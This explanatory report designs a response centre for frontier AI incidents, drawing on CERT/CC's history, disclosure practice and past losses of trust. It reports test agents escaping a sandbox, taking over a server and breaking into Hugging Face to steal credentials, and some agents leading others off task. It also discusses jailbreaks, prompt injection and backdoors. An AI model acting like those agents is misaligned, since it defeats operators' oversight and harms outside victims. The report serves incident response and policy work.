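# Designing an emergency response centre for frontier AI incidents

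## What an AI response centre is and what it would respond to

An AI response centre is a standing body that receives reports of incidents involving frontier AI models, assesses them and coordinates the response of those affected. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that train them, called developers, are usually involved in an incident, sometimes before they know it has happened. The idea of a response centre comes from computer security, which has had such teams since 1988.

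Suppose the head of security at a platform where people publish AI models and datasets calls the centre on a Monday. Over the weekend, an intruder broke into the platform's servers, collected passwords and access keys, and moved from one group of machines to the next in thousands of small actions. The caller is fairly sure the intruder was an AI system, but does not know which model was behind it, who started it, or whether it is now in another company's systems.

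The platform Hugging Face was in roughly this position in July 2026. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the model was still unidentified. The intruders were test agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not yet know that they had broken out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. A centre holding reports from both companies might have matched them sooner, but only if OpenAI had reported an earlier break-in by its agents into one of its own servers, which its staff had found on 5 July.

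### The existing bodies that proposals draw on

The oldest model is the computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, also known as a computer emergency response team (CERT). The Software Engineering Institute's *Resources for Creating a CSIRT* describes such teams as responsible for receiving, reviewing and responding to reports of computer security incidents. The first, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, was set up after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the internet in 1988. Many countries now have a national team. The think tank New America found that some are in ministries, some in police or intelligence agencies and some outside government, and that their authority and funding vary just as widely. CSIRTs specialise in software and networks, and their traditional work does not include testing AI models for dangerous behaviour.

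An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects reports of threats from companies in one sector, such as electricity or banking, analyses them, and passes them back to its members with advice on protecting themselves. The National Council of ISACs, the coordinating body that these centres formed in 2003, has 28 member organisations. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* describes ISACs as private-sector bodies that are outside the federal government by design. Because an ISAC serves its members, one would have helped most in the July case if the victim and the company whose agents did the damage had both belonged to it.

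AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. The US institute, which has changed its name from AISI to CAISI to CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the federal AI Action Plan, which directs NIST and the institute to work with industry so that incident response teams have standards, procedures and equipment that cover AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", the gear that responders carry to a site. A safety institute may understand models better than any CSIRT does, but this task is to help equip other teams and, as written, does not include handling incidents itself.

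*Team Types Within the Context of Services Frameworks* (2024), published by FIRST, the international forum of response teams, treats computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) and information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) as distinct types. It also lists teams that handle flaws in a company's own products and operations centres that monitor its networks. An AI response centre would come closest to a CSIRT that coordinates other teams, with an ISAC's standing ties to companies and a safety institute's knowledge of models. There is no ready template for this combination, and FIRST left national and sector-wide teams to later versions of its definitions.

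### Weights, safeguards and agents

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Copies do not wear out and cannot be recalled.

Most users send requests to a served model, whose weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The developer can therefore keep logs, refuse requests, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model for everybody at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and people run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. The developer can publish a better version later, but the old copies will still work.

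Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping with harmful things. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others are outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or staff who look for suspicious accounts. Users of a served model sometimes get around these safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Someone who has the weights can do so more easily, by leaving out the filters and training the model not to refuse.

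Safeguards can also obstruct incident responders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack log, which held more than 17,000 recorded events, with frontier models hosted by outside providers, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A response centre that relied only on externally hosted models could be blocked in the same way during an emergency.

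An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, browsing the web, sending messages or spending money. It receives a goal, takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, possibly for days and without anyone checking each one. Many agents can run from the same weights at the same time and pass messages to each other. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and often turn off some safeguards to find the limits of what the model can do. Losing track of a capable agent in this state is dangerous. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said in the summer of 2026 that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations.

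### Control incidents and near-misses

The closest thing to an official vocabulary for such events is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. This is joint guidance from October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks. Since that autumn, US official documents have used "super intelligence" or "SI" where nearly everyone else writes "AI", so the agencies' "SI control incident" is an AI control incident in ordinary language.

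The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the rules, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The rules can be implicit, so an incident can occur even if the operator never explicitly prohibited the action. It can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

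A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. In May 2026, for example, an agent in training at OpenAI tried and failed to reach the internet by attacking an internal software store, which looks like a near-miss. Later that month, other agents succeeded with the same type of attack. That looks like a control incident, even if they harmed nobody.

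Both definitions are imprecise. Much depends on how "significant" is interpreted, and the agencies list severity scores as future work while advising each organisation to set its own criteria. Two developers could therefore file the same event under different categories, or one could decide not to file it at all. The agencies' own descriptions also vary. In its press release of 20 October, NSA (2026) describes actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, such as moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems. Read literally, that would exclude many events that stayed inside a laboratory, which are the ones a centre could learn from before anyone gets hurt.

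The guidance also distinguishes control incidents from the cybersecurity incidents that CSIRTs have always handled. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The July intrusion was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. But NIST, NSA and CISA point out that a control incident may involve no hacking. An agent might move physical machinery without permission, contact outsiders, or make unauthorised payments. A centre staffed only by network specialists would be poorly placed to judge such incidents.

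Actions that an outside attacker instructed do not count as control incidents. The agencies' examples are prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent reads and treats as an order, and a model with a backdoor, which somebody has deliberately prepared to misbehave on a signal. The exclusion makes sense because responders would need a different remedy and would call different people. If an agent empties a bank account because a web page told it to, responders can look for the attacker and take down the page. If it empties the account without anyone telling it to, the cause lies in the model's training, the task or the operator's controls, and other copies of the model might do the same under similar conditions at companies that have had no warning.

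This rule works well for sorting finished cases, but it would work badly for deciding which calls to take, because the caller usually cannot know what kind of incident it is. Hugging Face assumed a malicious attacker, perhaps one using a jailbroken served model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and went to the police. That was sensible, but the assumption about the source was wrong. A centre that took only control incidents would have sent Hugging Face elsewhere.

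OpenAI found that messages from some agents in a group had led others to stray from their task. The definition also leaves unclear whether a fellow agent counts as an "adversarial source". Since the definition covers "one or more" agents, the practical course is to treat the group as a single source.

### Four classes of incident

In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm caused by the use or failure of AI systems. NIST planned separate guidance for each. Dividing incidents further by who can stop the harm helps when designing a centre.

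| Class | Who is likely to see it first | Who can stop it | Does a fix exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control incident | The operator, if monitoring works; otherwise the victim | The operator, while the agents and weights remain on machines it controls | Partly: security holes close quickly, the model's behaviour changes slowly |
| Misuse of a served model | The developer, from its logs, or the victim | The developer | Partly: bans and better filters, which users may get round |
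| Capability leak | The developer after a theft; anyone after publication; possibly nobody | Nobody completely, once copies spread | No recall; others can strengthen their defences |
| Attack on an AI system | Whoever runs the system | The operator, often with the developer's help | Often for ordinary software flaws; only partly for prompt injection |

Control incidents look the most tractable because one company can switch the agents off, but in the July case the victim noticed first, and the company did not know it had a reason to act. Repair is also slower than in ordinary software. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* contrasts AI with conventional programs, where engineers can trace a defect to a line of code and verify the patch by replaying the failure. A model's outputs are probabilistic, so a failure that does not recur in ten trials may still recur in the eleventh.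 Within days, OpenAI could block the holes its agents had used, but it had no patch for the research model that did most of the damage, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model.

When someone misuses a served model, they direct it to do something harmful, such as carry out a hacking campaign or a step towards a bioweapon. The developer is in a strong position to respond because it can read the logs and close accounts. But Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state that spreads its operations over multiple accounts. Closing the accounts that the developer has found may only make the state more careful with the others.

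A capability leak is the loss of control over who can use a dangerous ability. It can happen when model weights are stolen or published, when a jailbreak spreads, or when the ability is copied into another model. The two NIST categories separate some of these cases, counting model theft as an attack on AI and the training of an uncensored model on another model's outputs as misuse. For a responder they belong together, because in each case people outside the developer's control can now use the ability. The developer may still block a jailbreak on its own service, but it cannot block a model running on someone else's computer. In that case, it is more useful for the response centre to contact the people whom the ability threatens.

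Attacks on an AI system are the class of incident most familiar to existing CSIRTs. They include poisoned training data, tampered components and prompt injection. Where the weakness is in ordinary software, CSIRTs can use their existing methods of finding the flaw, telling the supplier and distributing the patch. An incident can also move from one class to another. A theft of weights is an attack until the weights leave the developer's systems, and a capability leak after that. A control incident would become a leak if an agent copied its own weights to an outside machine.

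Much of what Raunak and Cihon list as malfunction, including false statements and flattery that feeds a user's delusions, falls outside all four classes. These do harm, but mostly through a product's everyday behaviour, which an emergency centre would be poorly suited to handle.

### The working cycle

NIST, NSA and CISA group ten voluntary practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices build on existing cybersecurity guidance and are mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The case for a centre is that each stage leaves work that a single company cannot do alone.

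To prepare, a company limits what its agents can reach, builds ways to cut them off quickly, and assumes that they will find any mistakes in its systems. It also rehearses its response and opens a channel for outsiders to report incidents. That channel is of little use to a victim who does not know whose agent it is dealing with. A centre would give that victim one number to call, provided it already had staff, contacts at the developers and access to evidence.

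Detection means monitoring the agents and checking that the monitoring works. The agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone for this. Johnson reported that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in tests because of the volume of data. A centre sees none of this data directly. For a centre, detection means triage, or sorting reports by severity and urgency, and recognising when two reports describe the same event.

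Under "respond", the agencies list collecting evidence and then shutting down the unwanted activity. These steps can conflict, because killing an agent at once may destroy the record of what it was doing, while waiting lets it continue. Containment, which means stopping the spread before anyone understands the cause, may also require action at companies that have never heard of the original caller.

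Recovery means deciding when to restart. The agencies want companies to verify and strengthen their containment first, and to involve executives who have been briefed on the risks. OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server and resumed its hacking tests two days later, on 7 July 2026. The next day, agents were on the public internet.

Reporting covers the affected parties, the government and the public. It comes last in the list, although the agencies intend the practices to apply throughout an incident. For a centre it has to come first, because the other work can't begin until somebody reports an incident. In November 2026 it was still unsettled who had to report to whom. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants, still listed the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers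 and users as future work.

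## How CERT/CC works and which of its assumptions hold for AI

When the Morris worm began to spread on 2 November 1988, network administrators had no agreed place to report an emergency. By midnight it had reached more than a thousand computers. According to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), a warning that someone at Harvard posted early the next morning took 26 hours to reach MIT, in the same city. Staff at Los Alamos got their first patch that evening and had trouble finding out who had written it or whether it was reliable. On 8 November, people who had fought the worm met and asked for a centre where administrators could report problems and get solutions. Six days later, according to Claims Journal (2015), Craig Fields of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran into Larry Druffel, the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software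 Engineering Institute (SEI), and they agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh. DARPA (1988) announced the team in December and said it had chosen the SEI for its close ties to the military, industry and researchers.

### From a report to a public advisory

CERT/CC began as an emergency service, but the procedure it now publishes is for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers could exploit, whether or not anyone has done so yet. The usual name for this work is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC reduces it to two questions that people who know of a flaw keep asking: what to do with the information, and who else to tell. They stop when the answers are "nothing" and "no one". On CERT/CC's own account, a case goes like this:

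1. Someone who has found a flaw, usually a security researcher, fills in a form and asks for help.
2. Analysts try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time.
3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor, the company that makes the product. CERT/CC asks the vendor to log in to VINCE, its online platform for handling cases, and check whether the report is accurate.
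4. CERT/CC plans a publication date, by default 45 days after its first attempt to reach the vendor. The date is negotiable.
5. The vendor develops a patch, with help if necessary. CERT/CC also alerts downstream vendors, whose products contain the same flaw, and tries to get the patch to them privately. If the original vendor never answers, CERT/CC warns the downstream vendors, sends a reminder and publishes anyway.
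6. CERT/CC or the vendor gives the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. The vendor and the reporter see a draft of the advisory, typically a week or two before publication.
7. On the agreed date CERT/CC publishes the advisory, explaining how to get the patch or limit the damage.

CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day default on a security mailing list in October 2000. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw's details after 45 days even if no patch exists. Active exploitation can bring the date forward, and a flaw that requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system can push it back. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough enough deadline for a large company. It rejects indefinite secrecy because, in its experience, people who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw often publish it themselves to force the vendor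 to act. People who report a flaw to CERT/CC remain free to publish it, even after CERT/CC has taken the case.

### Five design choices and the evidence for them

The founders believed that one well-known contact point would get warnings and fixes to people faster. Most of the evidence comes from the worm, which spread before such a contact point existed. The centre that monitored the military network mistook the worm for routine activity and received no calls about it until early on 3 November, hours after several universities had noticed it. Edward DeHart of the SEI listed a reliable 24-hour contact point first when describing the new team's services to administrators (DeHart, 1989). Still, an informal network of experts had largely purged the worm within 48 hours without any centre, and DARPA's scientists warned that a formal mechanism would have to be at least as efficient.

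People also need to know that a contact point exists before they can use it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

The events of 1988 clearly show the need for a technically competent host. Computer scientists who knew each other worked out how the worm operated, while government staff did not, and participants in the November meeting warned that these scientists would have to trust any new centre before they helped it. The evidence for a neutral host is weaker. The SEI was independent of the vendors because it had no operating system to sell, but it relied on the government as a federally funded research centre sponsored by DARPA, with an Air Force command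 as its executive agent. Similar reliance could be awkward for an AI centre if the government were a major customer of the developer involved.

There is a good argument for voluntary, confidential reporting, but little data. In a 1988 memo recounted in Communications of the ACM, the DARPA scientists William Scherlis and Stephen Squires proposed a response team staffed around the clock. They reasoned that people would discuss infections on their own networks only with a team they trusted to respect their privacy. CERT/CC still withholds a reporter's name from the vendor on request, and its system is one of only three in the survey by Longpre and colleagues that accept anonymous reports. None of this shows how many more people report because of these protections. A voluntary centre can also miss the report it most needs, which in July 2026 would have been OpenAI's report of the break-in on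 its own server.

CERT/CC has no power to punish a vendor. Its leverage comes from setting the date on which a vulnerability will be published. There is some evidence that this works. A 2010 study by Arora and colleagues, cited by Longpre and colleagues, found that disclosure sped up patching. This supports having a deadline, though it does not show that a body with penalties would do worse. Outside testers of AI models have much less leverage. Gleave, who has tested models before release, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen, but dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetable for updating safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks that bear on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot publish without consent. A centre modelled on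 CERT/CC would need developers to accept a publication date they do not control.

DARPA also preferred many sister teams to one large one. It argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house for so many kinds of system, and presented CERT/CC as a prototype for other communities to copy, which they did. The National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* describes several teams offering 24-hour service after the worm, and by 1994 the members of FIRST included teams from the US Air Force and the British government. This shows that other institutions found the design useful, but not that several small teams work better than one large one. The Department of Defense itself wanted a central national centre, modelled on the SEI's team. For frontier AI, a few developers hold most of the knowledge of the models, which weakens DARPA's argument on the technical side.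 But an agent can break into a hospital or a bank in any country, and local teams will know those systems better, so the argument is stronger when it comes to helping victims.

### Patches, vendors, evidence and readers

CERT/CC describes the goal of coordination as producing a patch. That goal only partly suited the response to the 1988 Morris worm. Programmers at Berkeley posted a fix for the flawed mail program within hours, and it was simple enough to dictate over the telephone. But the worm also got in by guessing weak passwords, and the only remedy for that was to persuade users to choose better ones.

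With frontier models, much more of the problem is like the passwords. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, and treated whether a model can be "patched" as an open question. Of these companies, 36% had no disclosure channel at all. Where policies addressed particular AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. Companies seem most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) also advises that patching alone is insufficient, because AI systems change their behaviour during operation.

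The assumption therefore holds for the software around a model but mostly fails for the model itself, as OpenAI found in July. An AI centre would spend much of its time coordinating stopgaps, such as cutting off an agent's network access or limiting who can use a model. A 45-day deadline is too long for these, since the developer may need to act within the hour, and could easily be too short for retraining and testing the model.

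CERT/CC's procedure also assumes that there are many vendors, and much of its value comes from finding them all. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an AI centre could easily keep emergency contacts for all of them. Many more companies offer those models through their own products. People can use Anthropic's model Claude, for example, through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Some jailbreaks also work on many developers' models, and Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving a report do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to notify each developer separately. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a coordination centre that would route reports by tag, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to all reports about one version of its Llama model.

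CERT/CC's method carries over well to such shared flaws. It is less useful when an agent escapes from one developer's test environment. If that developer fails to answer, the centre can warn the companies that rent access to the model, but those companies can't repair it and can only stop using it.

In 1988 the victims held nearly all the evidence, because the worm had copied itself onto their machines. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory put a protected computer on the network as bait and caught a copy. The main program was about 60,000 bytes of code and data. Programmers at MIT and Berkeley took it apart and had a preliminary reconstruction by 5 November, without needing the cooperation of the worm's author.

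The victim of an AI agent usually has only the traces of what the agent did. Hugging Face could not identify the model from its attack log. Whoever runs the agent keeps the instructions, the intermediate steps and the weights. Even the operator's records may be incomplete, as Microsoft warns that privacy defaults such as minimal logging and short retention limit the evidence available to investigators. Open-weight models are a partial exception because anyone can examine the weights, but whoever runs the model still holds the logs. Of the four assumptions, this one fails most completely. CERT/CC's analysts can often verify a report by studying the product, whereas analysts at an AI centre would need the developer's help to verify many of theirs, including reports in which the developer is at fault.

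Advisories are worth publishing if they help defenders more than attackers. CERT/CC has long tried to ensure this by withholding details that attackers could use. Government Technology reported that when CERT/CC introduced the 45-day rule, it continued to withhold exploits, meaning code that shows how to use a flaw. In 1988, MIT likewise kept its reconstruction of the worm's code private because many systems were still unprotected.

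The strongest reason to publish an advisory is that its readers can act on it. A business that reads about prompt injection can restrict what its agents read and which actions they can take without approval. A warning that runaway agents are stealing a certain type of credential lets potential victims check their logs and gives attackers little help. Users cannot act on a detailed advisory about a jailbreak of a served model, because they have nothing to install and only the developer can fix the problem, but anyone can try the method straight away.

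Keeping jailbreaks quiet also has drawbacks. Many already appear on social media, partly because the right channel is hard to find, according to Longpre and colleagues, and CERT/CC would recognise the pattern. CSET's *Securing AI* argued that disclosures of machine-learning flaws should include more exploits, because laboratory attacks often ignored obstacles such as poor lighting or the need to gain access first. That is reasonable for a camera attack that may never work outdoors, but a text jailbreak works as soon as somebody pastes it in. For text jailbreaks, an AI centre would do better to warn all affected developers privately and publish the details later, if at all.

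### The SEI's own experience with AI

The SEI was thinking about these problems before chatbots became popular. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. Academics knew the flaws well, but Spring and colleagues saw no clear line of communication between academics and the people who ran the systems, which CVE numbers might help to create.

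The institute then set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which Carnegie Mellon announced in November 2023 in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. It is structured like an ordinary computer security team, with AI specialists alongside the system administrators and network engineers. Its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, presented their lessons at a security conference in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that the first lesson was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. They occur throughout a system, and existing security processes are mature enough to build on.

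That is encouraging for anyone who wants to extend CERT/CC's method, but the team's remit partly explains the result, since a team that looks for security flaws will mostly find them. AISIRT concentrates on systems that defence and national security organisations use. Its definition of a vulnerability covers ordinary software flaws, weaknesses that let an attacker fool a model, and flaws that lead to combined cyber and AI attacks. It does not cover an agent that takes harmful actions without any attacker. The lessons also predate the agent break-ins of 2026.

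McIlvenny and Touhill also described where the usual method did not fit. The complexity of AI systems made it harder to sort reports, diagnose faults and trace their causes, and the tools for finding vulnerabilities were not yet good enough. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change. Some of these problems arise with other technologies too. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, a list that began with a 2014–2015 study of internet-connected devices, notes that many of the same difficulties apply to AI.

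Reporting needed more adjustment. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) had already described AI harm reporting as ad hoc, without the structured process that exists for software. CERT/CC's form covered any company's product but accepted only vulnerabilities. McIlvenny and a colleague from the SEI therefore helped Longpre and colleagues build FLARE-AI, a reporting platform that also accepts hazards, incidents and other flaws. It has six required fields, against 13 on CERT/CC's form, and lets people send one report to several developers and coordinators. The designers also had to deal with illegal evidence. If a model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who attaches one as proof may be distributing illegal material, and only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this.

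By July 2026 FLARE-AI could send reports into VINCE, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. McIlvenny supports the link because a person who finds a flaw in one model rarely checks whether other vendors share it, whereas CERT/CC can. The process still produces CVE numbers and advisories, though. A CVE number would suit the vulnerability in the internal software store that OpenAI's agents attacked in May, but it is much less clear what the number would identify in the model that searched for the vulnerability.

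The link also adds to CERT/CC's work at a difficult time. In July 2026 more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a CVE Program (2026) forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and one of the community's concerns was that AI tools were increasing the number of reports. CERT/CC already turns away valid reports when it lacks the staff. A centre that has to answer emergency calls about runaway agents would need staff reserved for that work, who could not be moved to ordinary software flaws.

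## How security coordination centres have lost trust

Reserved staff can help only if people call them. CERT/CC cannot force anyone to report a flaw, and an AI centre modelled on it couldn't either, so nearly everything it knew would come from voluntary reports. Someone who reports a break-in hands over evidence that could embarrass their employer or interest the police. They can't check what the centre does with that evidence, so they can judge the centre only by its promises and past behaviour.

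A centre may not notice that it has lost this trust, because reports could stop coming in either when nothing is going wrong or when people no longer want to call. A scandal can also damage a centre's reputation without reducing reports, if there is nowhere better to send them. In the cases below, it therefore matters whether reporting fell or only the centre's reputation suffered, but there is little evidence on this.

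### Secondary use: the Tor research of 2014

Secondary use means taking information given for incident response and using it for another purpose, such as prosecution, intelligence or profit. The best-known scandal of this kind involved CERT/CC's host, the SEI, but did not start with a report to CERT/CC.

The Tor network hides who is visiting which website by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. An attacker who controls both the first and last computers in a chain can identify the user by matching the traffic that enters with the traffic that leaves. In 2014 the programme for Black Hat, a security conference, listed a talk by CERT researchers who said they had found a way to compromise Tor. The talk never took place. *How Tor's privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015) reports that the researchers also gave the Tor Project, which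 maintains the software, no advance notice of the weakness, and calls this particularly strange given CERT's own role in warning vendors.

In November 2015 the Tor Project alleged that the FBI had paid Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million to attack Tor's users. The FBI called this inaccurate. According to Motherboard's *Carnegie Mellon University Attacked Tor, Was Subpoenaed By Feds*, the university responded with a press release implying that it had been subpoenaed for the addresses it had collected.

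A February 2016 court order in the case of Brian Farrell settled part of the dispute. Prosecutors accused Farrell of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market. The order stated that the SEI had identified his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, during Defense Department-funded research on Tor. The FBI had then obtained the address by subpoena, as Help Net Security's *FBI subpoenaed Carnegie Mellon University for Tor-using suspect's IP address* also reported. Splinter's *Tor users captured by CMU had 'no reasonable expectation of privacy'* pointed out that the FBI did not need a warrant, which a judge would have had to sign.

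The order confirmed the military funding and the subpoena, but not the alleged payment. It also did not show that anyone had misused a report to CERT/CC; the FBI used data collected for research. Someone about to send CERT/CC a sensitive file would probably still worry, because the same institute held both the research data and the reports, and a subpoena can reach either.

The institute's reputation suffered. Headlines in Motherboard's *Brian Farrell* archive describe academics as "livid" and "concerned", and report researchers' predictions of harm to future work on the dark web. No published figures show whether CERT/CC received fewer reports afterwards.

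### Preferential access: the Internet Security Alliance

The Internet Security Alliance began on 19 April 2001, according to PLANSPONSOR's *New Alliance Offers Early Warning System* (2001). The SEI and CERT/CC set it up with the Electronic Industries Alliance, a federation of trade associations. According to a news report reproduced in *Cashing in on Vaporware*, companies would pay between $2,500 and $70,000 a year, depending on revenue, and would generally receive warnings about new threats 45 days before anyone else. Until then, CERT/CC had given its early warnings only to the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government.

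CERT/CC's 45-day deadline was meant to give vendors time to write patches, but under the new arrangement companies with no patch to write could buy the same advance notice. Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* noted in CERT/CC's defence that it would not collect the money directly, but this did not address the researchers' main complaint that they had reported the flaws for free and somebody was now charging for them. By August 2002 a contributor to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers, was describing CERT/CC as a body that withheld reported flaws from the public while telling its paying customers.

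In January 2003, Next Generation Security Software (NGSS), a security firm with 11 employees, stopped reporting flaws to CERT/CC in a dispute over the early warnings CERT/CC gave its paying sponsors. According to Internet News' *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*, NGSS's co-founder, Mark Litchfield, learned of the warnings when a vendor mentioned that government departments were already calling about flaws the vendor had not yet fixed. Litchfield wanted CERT/CC to sign a binding agreement not to share NGSS's findings early with sponsors. He said CERT/CC refused because its sponsors would not allow it. CERT/CC's manager, Jeff Carpenter, confirmed the talks but would not discuss them.

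In January 2003, Carpenter publicly defended the disclosure policy by saying that it had been available for more than two years and openly allowed early warnings to trusted partners. CERT/CC had also consulted vendors and the security community before releasing it. This was true, but the policy was older than the Alliance, so the people consulted may not have known that trusted partners would include paying members. Carpenter's better argument was that the operators of systems everyone depends on are exposed while they wait for a patch, and it is sometimes right to warn them first. That is a reason to choose recipients by need, but the Alliance's members got their warnings because they had paid, even though some, such as Boeing and FedEx, might well have qualified by need.

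NGSS's break with CERT/CC is the only case with direct evidence that reporting fell. NGSS published 49 alerts in 2002. At the time of the break it had 28 more waiting for patches, and CERT/CC knew about six of them. If that share was typical, CERT/CC lost roughly ten reports a year. No good measure exists of how many other researchers quietly stopped reporting to it. In March 2003 the Danish firm Secunia started a free mailing list to compete with CERT/CC's, and *Secunia Moves to Displace CERT, SecurityFocus* (Naraine, 2003) reported 100 sign-ups an hour. But those were readers rather than people with flaws to report. Distrust of CERT/CC may also not have been Secunia's only motive, since it was angry with Symantec and had a filtering service to sell.

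CERT/CC could lose ten reports a year without serious harm, but an AI centre would depend on a handful of developers for much of its evidence. If one of them withdrew, the centre might learn nothing more about that company's models except from victims.

### State appropriation: China's two-day rule

NGSS could withdraw, but China made reporting compulsory in 2021, when it adopted regulations on the security flaws of network products. According to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, newly found flaws must be reported to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days and must not be disclosed to foreign entities. Accounts differ on who has to report. The Record's *Dakota Cary* describes a duty on businesses operating in China. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, extends the duty to researchers.

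The rule's official purpose is to manage flaws and prevent security risks. But The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) pointed out that the rule lets Beijing see flaws in foreign software before the foreign vendor can patch them. Flaws that the vendor has not had time to fix, called zero-days, are valuable to anyone who wants to break into the product.

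In November 2022, the USCC stated that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, exploits flaws submitted to the government. The Strategist was more cautious, taking a Microsoft report from the same month to mean that fears of a stockpile had "likely been realised". The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later studied where the reports of flaws went and concluded, according to The Record, that the information is passed to state-sponsored hackers.

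Insurance Journal (2025) described leaked files attributed to i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, in which employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council researcher who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. This is probably the most vivid evidence, but it concerns a contest and the police, so it supports the general picture more than it supports any claim about the two-day rule.

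Together, this is strong evidence that flaws reported to the Chinese state reach people who use them in attacks. But none of it traces a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to a break-in, and China's government routinely denies sponsoring hackers.

The US government also keeps some flaws secret for intelligence or military use. It decides which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, describes that process as generally favouring disclosure. The Defense Department also received CERT/CC's confidential warnings well before the public did. The difference from China that matters most for trust is that an American researcher who disliked this could stop reporting.

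The number of reports is a poor measure of trust in the Chinese system, because people may comply with a legal duty to report without trusting the ministry. A fall in reports from China to foreign vendors would not necessarily show a loss of trust either, since the ban on foreign disclosure could reduce them even if nobody's opinion had changed.

### Political dismissal: the Cyber Safety Review Board

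The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major security failures in the United States and published its findings. President Biden created it by executive order, and it began work in 2022. The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown* compares it to the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

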